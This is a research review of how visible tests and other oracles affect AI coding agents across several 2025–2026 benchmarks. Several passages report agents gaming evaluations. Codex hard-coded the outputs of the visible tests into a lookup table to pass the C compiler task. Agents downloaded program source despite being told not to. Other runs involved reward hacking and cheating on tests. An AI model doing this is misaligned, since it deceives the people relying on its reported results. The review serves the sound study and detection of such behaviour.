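The need for a demo also makes the comparison uneven. To score the libraries from the runs without tests, the researchers had to write a demo for each one, and they wrote it to call the library, so none of these demos could have bypassed it. Missing library code is better evidence because it doesn't depend on who wrote the demo. All six libraries from the runs without tests could handle selection, sorting and resizing, while three of the 12 runs with access to the tests left at least one of these out of the library.

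Those demos could have affected the scores from runs without tests. One of them at first supplied navigation that the library lacked, and correcting this lowered the score from 170 to 148. Ma and colleagues put the remaining error at no more than 8 tests per run, which is too little to explain a gap of at least 32.

The instructions changed along with access to the tests. Agents with the tests also received a ready-made set of the original's example pages, and the looser instructions differed from the stricter ones in several ways. There is only weak evidence that the warning protected the Claude agent's libraries. Both of its affected runs came after the researchers removed the warning, but if the instructions made no difference, both would still occur without the warning one time in five.

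### When agents can read the tests

An earlier experiment tested an older model on many more tasks. Ding, Long and colleagues (2025) collected 104 Python libraries for *NL2Repo-Bench* and wrote a detailed description of each. An agent starts with the description and an empty folder, and must write the whole library. The evaluator then runs the original library's tests on the result. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code with those tests hidden, and again with all of them visible.

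| Size of original library | Tasks | Tests passed, hidden | Tests passed, visible | Libraries passing every test, hidden | Libraries passing every test, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 lines | 26 | 51.8% | 73.2% | 1 | 9 |
| 1,500 to 4,000 lines | 46 | 44.5% | 67.5% | 1 | 7 |
| Over 4,000 lines | 32 | 25.1% | 35.6% | 1 | 2 |
| All | 104 | 40.2% | 59.4% | 3 | 18 |

Visible tests helped least on the largest libraries. This result can still fit the idea that an oracle matters more as tasks get longer, because the simple model of errors and repairs also predicts a small gain when a task is so long that the agent fails with or without one. Sonnet 4.5 may have been too weak for the largest libraries even with the tests, and stronger models might gain more on them.

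A visible test also specifies part of the task. If a description leaves open whether 03/04/68 is in 1968 or 2068, an agent can learn the answer by reading a test that checks for 1968, before running anything. Ding and colleagues report that many failures came from details such as the exact form of a function that the tests required. Part of the gain may therefore have come from knowing more about the task rather than from catching mistakes. This matters less for the Microsoft experiment, where the agents already had the original program and could read only the names of the tests.

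The gains were even larger in *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In most of its tasks, an agent must rebuild a feature removed from an existing Python project, which takes about 790 lines of code on average. On a sample of 30 tasks, showing the agent the tests raised the number solved from 3 to 18 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 6 to 19 for GPT-5.1-Codex. In a separate trial, Gemini solved two fewer tasks and Codex one fewer when the researchers withheld the descriptions of how other code would call the feature. The visible tests must therefore have done much more than reveal the right function names.

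In both experiments, the agents could read the tests used to score them. Ding and colleagues call this a "cheating" scenario and use it to estimate an upper limit. Without held-out tests, we can't tell how many of the extra passes came from code that would also work on other inputs.

### Supplied tests compared with the agent's own

An agent without supplied tests can usually write its own. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written tests with the agent's own on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects. The system fixed 94.3% of the faults when it had the human-written tests, but only 68.0% when it wrote its own. When all of its own tests correctly reproduced the fault, it fixed 93.3%.

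Han and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is writing a correct test, and that fixing the fault afterwards is comparatively easy. The 93.3% somewhat overstates how easy the fixing is, because faults that are easy to reproduce are probably also easier to fix. But if the tests are correct, it seems to matter little who wrote them. Telling an agent to write tests does not have the same effect as having correct ones. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that instructions to write tests, or not to, changed the number of solved tasks by at most 13 out of 500.

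These repairs are short, so the results provide little evidence about work that takes weeks. Cheating does not appear to be the main reason supplied tests raise scores. Three programmers read 800 of the system's runs with human-written tests and found only seven in which it had cheated to pass a test. However, the system's designers had taken precautions, including blocking it from editing the tests.

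### Telling the agent only that it failed

An oracle can help even if it gives almost no information. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 programming requests. Each request starts a new conversation, and the agent builds on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests grade every request, but normally the agent never learns the result.

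In the comparison, an agent whose work failed received a message saying so and had one chance to repair it before the next request. The message did not say what was wrong. All ten models then completed more chains, with gains of 1 to 22 points, and for seven of them the gain was larger than chance would explain:

| Model | Chains completed without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% |
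| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% |

The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked. One reason is that the agent made each repair in a new conversation and had to work out again what it had built. GPT-6 Astra gained 16 points in a version where it kept its earlier conversation, compared with 3 when it started new ones, although the researchers counted completed chains differently in the two versions.

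A second attempt alone did not produce the gain when Cuadron and Gupta restarted three of the models on faulty code without telling them it was faulty. More specific information helped a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of its failures after one bare message and 29% after four, but 45% after a single message that named the failing tests.

The researchers also tested an oracle that wrongly rejected some correct work. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, working in one continuous conversation, lost at most 2 points when it rejected a tenth of their correct work, but lost most of the oracle's benefit when it rejected half. So an oracle that sometimes rejects correct work can still be worth having, at least if it catches every real failure, as this one did.

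The chains also provide direct evidence that missed mistakes build up. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests when they started from correct code. If failures were independent, an agent with that rate would complete 20 requests in a row 36% of the time. The agents completed 39% of chains without failing a request or breaking earlier work, or 51% if we include chains they had fixed by the end. After a missed failure, agents failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started the same request from the original developers' code. After a successful repair, they did as well as usual on the next request.

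### What the experiments show together

| Experiment | What the agent gained | What the score measures | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Could run the tests, but not read them | Tests passed | 76% | Over 99% in the 11 runs that used them |
| Ding and colleagues | Could read the tests | Tests passed | 40% | 59% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Could read the tests | Features completed | 10% and 20% | 60% and 63% |
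| Han and colleagues | Human-written tests in place of its own | Faults fixed | 68% | 94% |
| Cuadron and Gupta | A message that its work had failed, and one repair | Chains completed | 38% to 67% | 45% to 74% |

Having an oracle improved tested behaviour in all five experiments, usually by a lot when the agent could find out which behaviour was wrong. We can't average the gains into one figure because the models, tasks and scores all differ. In the Microsoft experiment, agents that could read the original program but had no tests to run still got about three quarters of the tested behaviour right.

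The gains in overall quality are probably smaller, because each experiment scored the agent with largely the same tests it had used while working. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which an AI system could see the real test for a fault while repairing it. Some repairs passed that test but failed others that the researchers had held back. In the five experiments, only the Microsoft audit measured a requirement the agents could not test, and the agents with tests did worse on it.

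None of the five experiments varied both the oracle and the task length with current models. The longest Microsoft run took the agent less than four hours. The experiments therefore support the claim that oracles help agents, but they do not measure how much more an oracle helps on a project that would take a person months.

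## What do benchmarks that rebuild existing programs show?

Two benchmarks from 2026, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, come closer to projects of that length. In both, an agent has to rebuild an existing program that it can run, without access to the source code. Their results look contradictory, because Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved none of ProgramBench's 200 tasks in May but had a solve rate of 56% on MirrorCode in June.

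In both MirrorCode and ProgramBench, the agent can use the original program as an oracle. It can do differential testing by running the original on any input and comparing the output with that of its own version. MirrorCode also provides a large set of tests, while on ProgramBench the agent must work out for itself which inputs are worth trying.

### How the two benchmarks work

Epoch AI built MirrorCode with METR. In this benchmark, agents try to rebuild 25 command-line programs, from small Unix utilities to interpreters and compression tools. The agent gets the original program, its documentation, example tests, and a tool that scores the agent's code on the visible tests without ending the session. On average, 34% of the tests are held out, so an agent cannot succeed by storing the answers. An agent solves a task only if its program prints exactly what the original prints in every test,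 including the held-out ones.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) turns 200 open-source projects into tasks, ranging from small terminal tools to FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The agent gets the program and its documentation but no tests. Another AI agent, which could read the source code, wrote most of the benchmark's tests. It measured which lines of the original code its tests ran and kept adding tests to reach the rest. The researchers then discarded any test that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed.

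| | MirrorCode, June 2026 paper | MirrorCode, leaderboard | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 15, without the small ones | 200 |
| Language of the new program | Six languages for small and medium programs | Two, usually Go and Ada | Agent's choice |
| Tests the agent can run | About two thirds | About two thirds | None |
| Limit for each attempt | 1 billion tokens, except on large programs; no time limit | 10 billion tokens and 7 days | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
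| Condition for solving a task | Pass every test | Pass every test | Pass every test |

### MirrorCode's results

Epoch AI and METR published early results in April 2026, and *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented them as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. The full benchmark followed in June. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the tested models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt a large one. When a model failed, it typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

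The best-known case is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that rebuilding it would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but they count as failures because a program must pass every test. The test they failed covers an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates.

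One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The run presumably failed, since no model solved any of the large programs.

These figures, including the 56% from June, come from the paper's settings and are not comparable with scores on Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs, which should lower a model's score, and allows ten times as many tokens on medium programs, which may raise it. It also has a seven-day limit, which would have stopped the 19-day run. Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

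A reader of *The Epoch Brief* objected that the target programs are mostly collections of standard functions, with many examples in the training data and little overall design. The earlier objection to Greenblatt's account was similar, that agents do well on long tasks that split into short ones. An agent could build gotree's 40 commands largely one at a time. It would still have to choose a structure they could all share, but gotree is better evidence that agents can keep working for a long time than that they can design a complicated system.

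### ProgramBench's results

Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May, and none fully solved any task. Opus 4.7 did best on their looser measure, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. It passed 51% of the tests on the average task and 74% on the average easy task.

The score of zero stood for about a week. In an interview with lead author John Yang shortly after the release, Snorkel AI noted that a GPT model had just solved a task. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 at high effort solved one task out of 200, or 0.5%.

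Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 also passed more tests, averaging 59% per task compared with 52% for Opus 4.6, which had the highest average in May. Stronger models have since replaced all of these models, so the results do not show how well current agents would do.

### Why one failed test matters so much

Both benchmarks count a task as solved only if the new program passes every test. If a task has n tests and the program passes each with probability p, independently of the others, then

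P(task solved) = p^n

ProgramBench's tasks have between 224 and 14,645 tests, with a median of 770. The formula gives these chances of solving a task:

| Chance of passing each test | 224 tests | 770 tests | 14,645 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 0.04% | Practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 80% | 46% | Practically 0% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 93% | 23% |

On a task with 770 tests, a program with a 99% chance of passing each test almost never passes them all. At 99.9% per test, the chance of passing them all is nearly half, and at 99.99% it is 93%. A model can therefore improve for a long time before its score moves, and then the score can jump. This also explains how a model could almost solve most tasks but fully solve few. At 99.8% per test, it would fully solve only about a fifth of tasks this size.

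In practice, failures cluster, as they do on other long tasks. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent left six groups of functions out of its version of gomplate, a program that fills in text templates, and 126 tests failed together. Clustering makes full success more common than the formula predicts. If a model rebuilds nine out of ten programs perfectly and passes 90% of the tests on the tenth, it passes 99% of all tests, as in the first row of the table, but solves 90% of the tasks.

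The same runs look much better or worse depending on the share of tests a program must pass to count as a success. GPT-5.5 passed at least half the tests on 69% of ProgramBench tasks, at least 70% of the tests on 42.5% of tasks, at least 90% of the tests on 5.5% of tasks, and all of the tests on 0.5% of tasks. Someone who needs an exact replacement for an old program would care about the last figure, while someone who wants a useful first version might care more about the others.

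The threshold alone cannot explain the gap between the benchmarks, because MirrorCode uses the same threshold and its tasks also have hundreds or thousands of tests. But it magnifies the effect of any other difference. If visible tests, more time or clearer documentation raised the chance of passing each test from 99% to 99.9%, the share of tasks solved could rise from near zero to about half.

### Can an agent discover everything ProgramBench tests?

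When a task counts as solved only if every test passes, one test of something the agent could not have known makes the task practically impossible. Yang and colleagues argue that ProgramBench has no such tests, because the agent can run any command that a test runs and see the result. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the program's documentation. In five tasks, the output could plausibly have depended on details such as how the original program rounds numbers, but they found no tests that checked those details.

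A critic found an apparent counterexample in the published tests. The tests for seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences, use two subcommands that are missing from the documentation given to the agent being tested. One of them, `kfreq`, counts short sequences. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code and, according to the critic, had identified the subcommands as undocumented.

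If the critic is right, the audit missed at least one case. An agent could see what `kfreq` does by running it, but it would first have to guess the name from nearly 12 million possible combinations of five lowercase letters. It could write a script to try them all, but Yang and colleagues regard this kind of blind probing as undesirable. A model that had memorised seqtk's source code during training would not have to guess, so the tests for `kfreq` may reward memorisation.

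One bad task out of 200 would barely affect the overall score, and the seqtk example doesn't show how many others there are. A related complaint is that in one task, about 10% of the tests were labelled as ones the original program had failed. This complaint is weaker, because those tests don't count towards the score and the label is a sign that the filter worked. But the filter can't remove a test that the original program passes and no agent could anticipate.

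MirrorCode's developers tried to avoid the problem when they chose the programs. Yang and colleagues report that, for the April version, the developers hand-picked four programs that "seemed feasible for a human software engineer to reimplement". Yang and colleagues rejected this approach because people disagree about which details of a program's behaviour matter, and because checking by hand does not scale to hundreds of tasks.

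Visible tests also make hidden features easier to find. If seqtk were a MirrorCode task, one visible test of `kfreq` would show the agent that the subcommand exists, and the agent could then explore it by running the original program.

Even a fair task can be very hard to complete perfectly. One engineer who attempted MirrorCode tasks to provide a human comparison did not recall passing every test on any of them, despite using a tool that generated random inputs to find unusual cases. Most programs have bugs, and an exact copy must reproduce them, so the engineer sometimes had to spoil a clean design to match the original's wrong answers.

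Vetto, a different group, built *ProgramBench Vetted* to try to make such tasks fairer, after auditing the released tasks and finding problems with duplicate tests, the agent's working environment, fairness and opportunities to cheat. It is a separate set of 50 tasks and does not correct the original 200. Five AI models write tests for each program in up to 15 separate attempts, and Vetto removes tests that check the same behaviour twice. Other agents look for leaks and faulty tests, repair what they can and pass difficult cases to people, who make the final decisions.

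Duplicate tests matter mainly for partial scores. If 50 tests check one behaviour and a single test checks another, the share of tests passed is a poor measure of the share of behaviour that works. Vetto's audit supports the view that the original tests needed more checking, but scores on 50 new tasks cannot show how much the faults lowered scores on the original 200.

### What happens when the agent explores first

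Some of ProgramBench's difficulty comes from how agents use the oracle they have. Chen and colleagues split each task between two agents, neither of which sees any tests. The first runs the original program, tries unusual inputs and combinations of options, and writes a specification. A new agent, running the same model, then receives the specification along with the program and documentation and writes the code.

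For all four models they tried, this raised the average share of tests passed:

| Model | One agent | Specification first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 59.0% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% |

With GPT-5.5, the share of tasks on which the agent passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 1.5% to 6.5%. One possible reason is that a written specification keeps findings where the agent can see them. In the gomplate run, the agent found the full list of functions on its fourth turn, but it never mentioned six groups of them again and left them out of the program. The exploring agents also ran slightly more of the original's code, 58% compared with 55% for GPT-5.5 working as a single agent.

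Agents that worked alone used a median of 22 to 177 of their 1,000 turns, depending on the model, and none reached the limit, so the limit did not stop them. Chen and colleagues conclude that more computing power would not have helped, because the agents stopped when they believed they understood enough. But nobody made those agents continue, so we don't know what they would have achieved. The two-stage method itself uses more computing power on each task, because it adds a whole run to explore the program, so some of its benefit may come from the extra work and not from writing a specification.

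### Did the models remember the original programs?

Both benchmarks use open-source programs, so the original code may be in a model's training data. The model could then rebuild a program partly from memory and rely less on an oracle.

According to *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, a summary of MirrorCode's April results, the developers screened for memorisation by leaving out programs whose code a model could reproduce word for word. In the full benchmark, Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs that had passed the screen and failed to rebuild programs that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memory did not dominate the results but may have contributed.

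The successes on screened programs are better evidence than the failures, which are harder to interpret because large, famous programs are probably both the most memorised and the most difficult. A screen for exact copying can also miss partial knowledge, since a model that can't recite gotree's code might still remember its commands, file formats and algorithms.

Ofir Press, who co-wrote ProgramBench, argues that first scores near zero show that models had not memorised the answers (Press, 2026). The scores show only that memory was not enough to produce a perfect program. A model could have remembered enough to pass half the tests and still have an all-tests score of zero.

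Yang and colleagues also made agents write in a different language from the original program's, so that they could not simply repeat remembered code. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and hardly changed for the others. The Opus models may have relied on memory, or they may just write worse code in the other languages. The rule led many agents to choose Python, which could explain the improvements. Agents could still reuse remembered designs, since an algorithm learned from a C program works equally well in Go.

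An agent with internet access can look up a program's source code instead of relying on memory. In early trials, Claude Opus 4.5 identified a program from its help text and downloaded the source. Yang and colleagues then gave four models internet access, told them not to look up the source code, and had nine AI judges read each run. A majority of judges flagged cheating in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. For the first three models, looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the violations.

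Those rates depend on what the judges counted as cheating. For Opus 4.6, at least one judge disagreed with the others on 57% of tasks. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 read the code of other packages that the original program relied on, but not the program's own code. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. The researchers decided they could not police such cases reliably, so they blocked internet access for the main benchmark. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the team has since described reward hacking even with the internet blocked.

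MirrorCode's agents have no internet access. Epoch AI also told an agent to get a high score by cheating, and none of its attempts succeeded with the current scaffold. This is good evidence that simple tricks don't work, though newer models might find ones that do.

### Why visible tests cannot take all the credit

Agents did well on MirrorCode, where they had tests, and badly on ProgramBench, where they had none. Some of the same models were run on both, which helps the comparison. Opus 4.7 solved 56% on MirrorCode and 0% on ProgramBench, and GPT-5.5 solved 44% and 0.5%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tests, because the benchmarks also differ in several other ways.

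MirrorCode uses programs selected for feasibility, while ProgramBench has a wider range, including some enormous projects. Size does not fully explain the difference in results, because ProgramBench's median program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, and the nine models in the May paper did not fully solve even the easiest tasks.

Some ProgramBench tests may check behaviour that an agent could not reasonably discover. One of MirrorCode's developers suspected early on that the tasks were unfair, that the agents' setup limited their performance, or both.

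Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task, compared with $251 on gotree. But the agents in the May paper ended 98.1% of runs themselves by submitting their work, so the six-hour limit rarely stopped them directly. The main exception was Opus 4.6, which ran out of time on 29 of its 200 tasks.

MirrorCode's scaffold condenses older material when a run outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, so the agent can continue for days. ProgramBench uses a deliberately minimal scaffold.

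The effects of budget and tests are also hard to separate, since agents in the Microsoft experiment worked much longer when they ran the supplied tests. Giving ProgramBench's agents a week might therefore achieve little unless they also had a way to find out that their programs were incomplete.

An ablation, meaning an experiment that removes one component and keeps everything else the same, could isolate the effect of the tests. Researchers could take MirrorCode's programs and run the same model with the same scaffold, documentation and budget under three conditions:

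1. The agent can run the original program but gets no tests.
2. The agent also gets the inputs from the visible tests, but no expected outputs and no scoring tool.
3. The agent gets the full visible tests and the scoring tool, as it does now.

The same held-out tests would grade all three. Any gain from the first condition to the second would come from knowing which inputs matter, since the agent can get the right outputs by running the original. Any further gain in the third would come from having a ready-made check and a clear sign of when to stop. The researchers could separate those two effects by repeating the experiment and making every agent keep working until it has used the same number of tokens.

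The researchers would need to report the share of held-out tests passed as well as the share of tasks solved. In June, every model reliably solved the small programs and none solved the large ones. Because a task counts as solved only if every test passes, removing the visible tests might appear to make no difference on large programs, even if the agents' work became much worse. Partial scores would let the researchers compare the effect on small, medium and large programs and find out whether visible tests matter more as the task gets longer.

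## Does passing the tests mean the software does what was asked?

Software that passes the tests often doesn't do what was asked. In 2026 experiments, agents wrote programs that passed nearly all the tests the agents could see but failed when a test combined two features. In another study, open-source maintainers would have sent back many changes written by agents that passed the tests.

Software can pass every test and still not do what was asked, even if each test checks a real requirement and a correct program would pass them all. Suppose a user asks for a date parser that handles two-digit years and ranges such as "3–5 April 2026". The suite has several tests for each feature but none for a range with a two-digit year, and the code for ranges assumes four digits. Testing every combination of features becomes impractical, since 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Some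 requirements also don't affect the parser's output, so no test of the output can check them. For example, the user may want other programmers to be able to add new date formats easily.

### Features tested singly and in combination

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' programs fail on combinations of features. The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a specification and a reference program that passes every test. The agent can run the visible tests, which check features one at a time, but not the held-out tests, which combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query and then filters the groups. The specification states that users will combine features, so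 the held-out tests should add no new requirements.

The benchmark's main measure is the gap between two pass rates:

Δ = s(visible) − s(held-out)

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 38 points. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a zero gap does not mean that a program works.

Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. A search program repeatedly prompted each agent for a new version and selected which version to build on. In about 2,000 runs, all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search method. More search did not reliably reduce this gap.

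The gap was larger on larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the value that only one run in ten exceeds, grew by 27 or 28 percentage points (the paper gives both figures) for every tenfold increase in the reference program's size. Between the smallest task and the largest, that adds up to about 50 points. The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation, and the larger tasks also had far fewer visible tests for their size:

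| Reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 5 |
| Larger programs | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1 |

By comparison, Bun's test suite has about 113 tests per 1,000 lines of the original Zig code. SpecBench therefore shows what happens when a program outgrows its tests, which is a realistic risk for new software but less so for a port that starts with a large test suite.

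### Deliberate gaming or ordinary incompleteness?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as gaming. But an agent that isn't gaming the tests could also produce a positive Δ. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, failures are independent, each visible test checks one feature, and each held-out test needs four. The program would pass 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the held-out ones.

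The measure cannot distinguish gaming from honest failure, so the researchers inspected the code. They sorted programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features did not work together, programs that missed unusual cases, and deliberate exploits, which were rare.

The clearest exploit was on the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler then recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program selected versions by their score on the visible tests, so it chose the table. An agent that rarely cheats can therefore still deliver a program that cheats if something else picks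 the highest-scoring version.

Failures to connect features were much more common. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows, with no shared record of which columns existed, so the grouping code could not find columns the join had created. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. It is closer to building to the test, like the unused library code in the Microsoft experiment.

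Adding visible tests for combinations did not consistently close the gap, so a lack of such tests is probably not the only reason agents neglected them. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, which has only 11 held-out tests, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely moved on several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are simply hard to get right. An agent that tries and fails is not gaming the tests, so the gap is better understood as the amount by which visible tests overstate a program's quality.

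Reading the code may be a better way to find deliberate cheating than using held-out tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which cheating was easy. A language model judge was very good at detecting clear cases, and held-out tests added little.

SpecBench also tested Carlini's C compiler, which was not built for the benchmark. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from 61 tests in which a compiler must reject invalid code, such as a function call with too many arguments. On valid programs that combined features, it passed over 97%, which is better than Lattner's review might suggest. The 83.3% is somewhat inflated, because half of the held-out tests came from the GCC torture tests that Carlini's agents had already used.

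Speed tests can mislead in a similar way. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster on its own, but training a full AI model with it was no faster or did not work. This isn't necessarily gaming either, since speeding up one small part may make little difference to overall training speed.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

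Tests rarely cover documentation, readability or a project's conventions. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with human review. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes, none was ready to merge.

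Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR (2026) published a larger comparison in March, this time with maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which changes came from an AI.

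The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. The models' average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score, or 35 points without the adjustment. Maintainers rejected some changes for their style, and some because they broke other code or did not solve the problem.

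The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The tasks were small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about long projects.

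Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI warns that tests written for one specific change can be too strict for other valid solutions. This seems to have been a small problem in METR's study. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one of those issues.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the decision to merge. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each. A maintainer decides which faults would block a merge. A solution with any blocking fault scores zero, and the others score according to how many of the maintainer's weighted criteria they meet. The grading includes several checks that ordinary test suites lack:

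- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, because a test that passes before the fix cannot detect the problem.
- The change must stay within limits on its size and on which files it touches.
- A language model compares the code with the maintainer's written standards.

In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The solution failed because the maintainer required correct use of the function for merging.

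Opus 4.8 had the highest scores in June, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter standards, and on this version Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero and none can score above 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have met every blocking criterion in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

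Cognition has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents, and in June it planned to keep FrontierCode's tasks private. This stops developers from training models on them, but outsiders also can't check whether the criteria are reasonable. The June post gives no score for human contributors. They might also fail many of the criteria, since METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes they saw.

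### Code that becomes harder to extend

A single review can miss problems that build up over many changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new request and extends its own earlier code, without seeing its previous conversation or any of the tests. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files and later has to add support for five other languages. An agent that assumes Python throughout its code will have to rewrite much of it.

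Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a known wasteful pattern. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate erosion, they first give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

A function's complexity here is roughly one plus the number of points where it can branch. Erosion is the total mass of functions with complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions.

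Suppose a date parser has one 64-line function with complexity 16 and four 16-line functions with complexity 2. The large function has a mass of 16 × √64 = 128, and the small ones have a mass of 2 × √16 = 8 each, so erosion is 128/160, or 80%. If a programmer splits the large function into four with complexity 5 each, erosion falls to zero because no function exceeds the cut-off of 10. The measure is sensitive to that cut-off, but it captures a familiar problem in which programmers keep adding special cases to one function until it is hard to change safely.

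Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one case, Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, partly by repeating nearly identical code for seven options.

The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, and the share of stages at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. No agent completed a whole problem. These trends could mean that the code became harder to extend, but later requests may also have been more difficult. Researchers could separate these two effects by giving agents the same late request with a cleaner version of the program.

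Asking for better code helped only partly. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, the average erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models they tried, such instructions improved the code at the start but did little to slow its decline.

### Human-written code has faults too

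People also write faulty code that passes its tests, so the agents' results mean little without a human baseline. METR's baseline was 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. When maintainers reviewed these changes again, they accepted 68%, which shows that some rejections reflect disagreement between reviewers. They accepted only a third to a half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. The comparison favours people, because their changes had already been through a review. With only 47 changes, the true human rate could also be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

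Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 human-maintained Python projects:

| | Human projects | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
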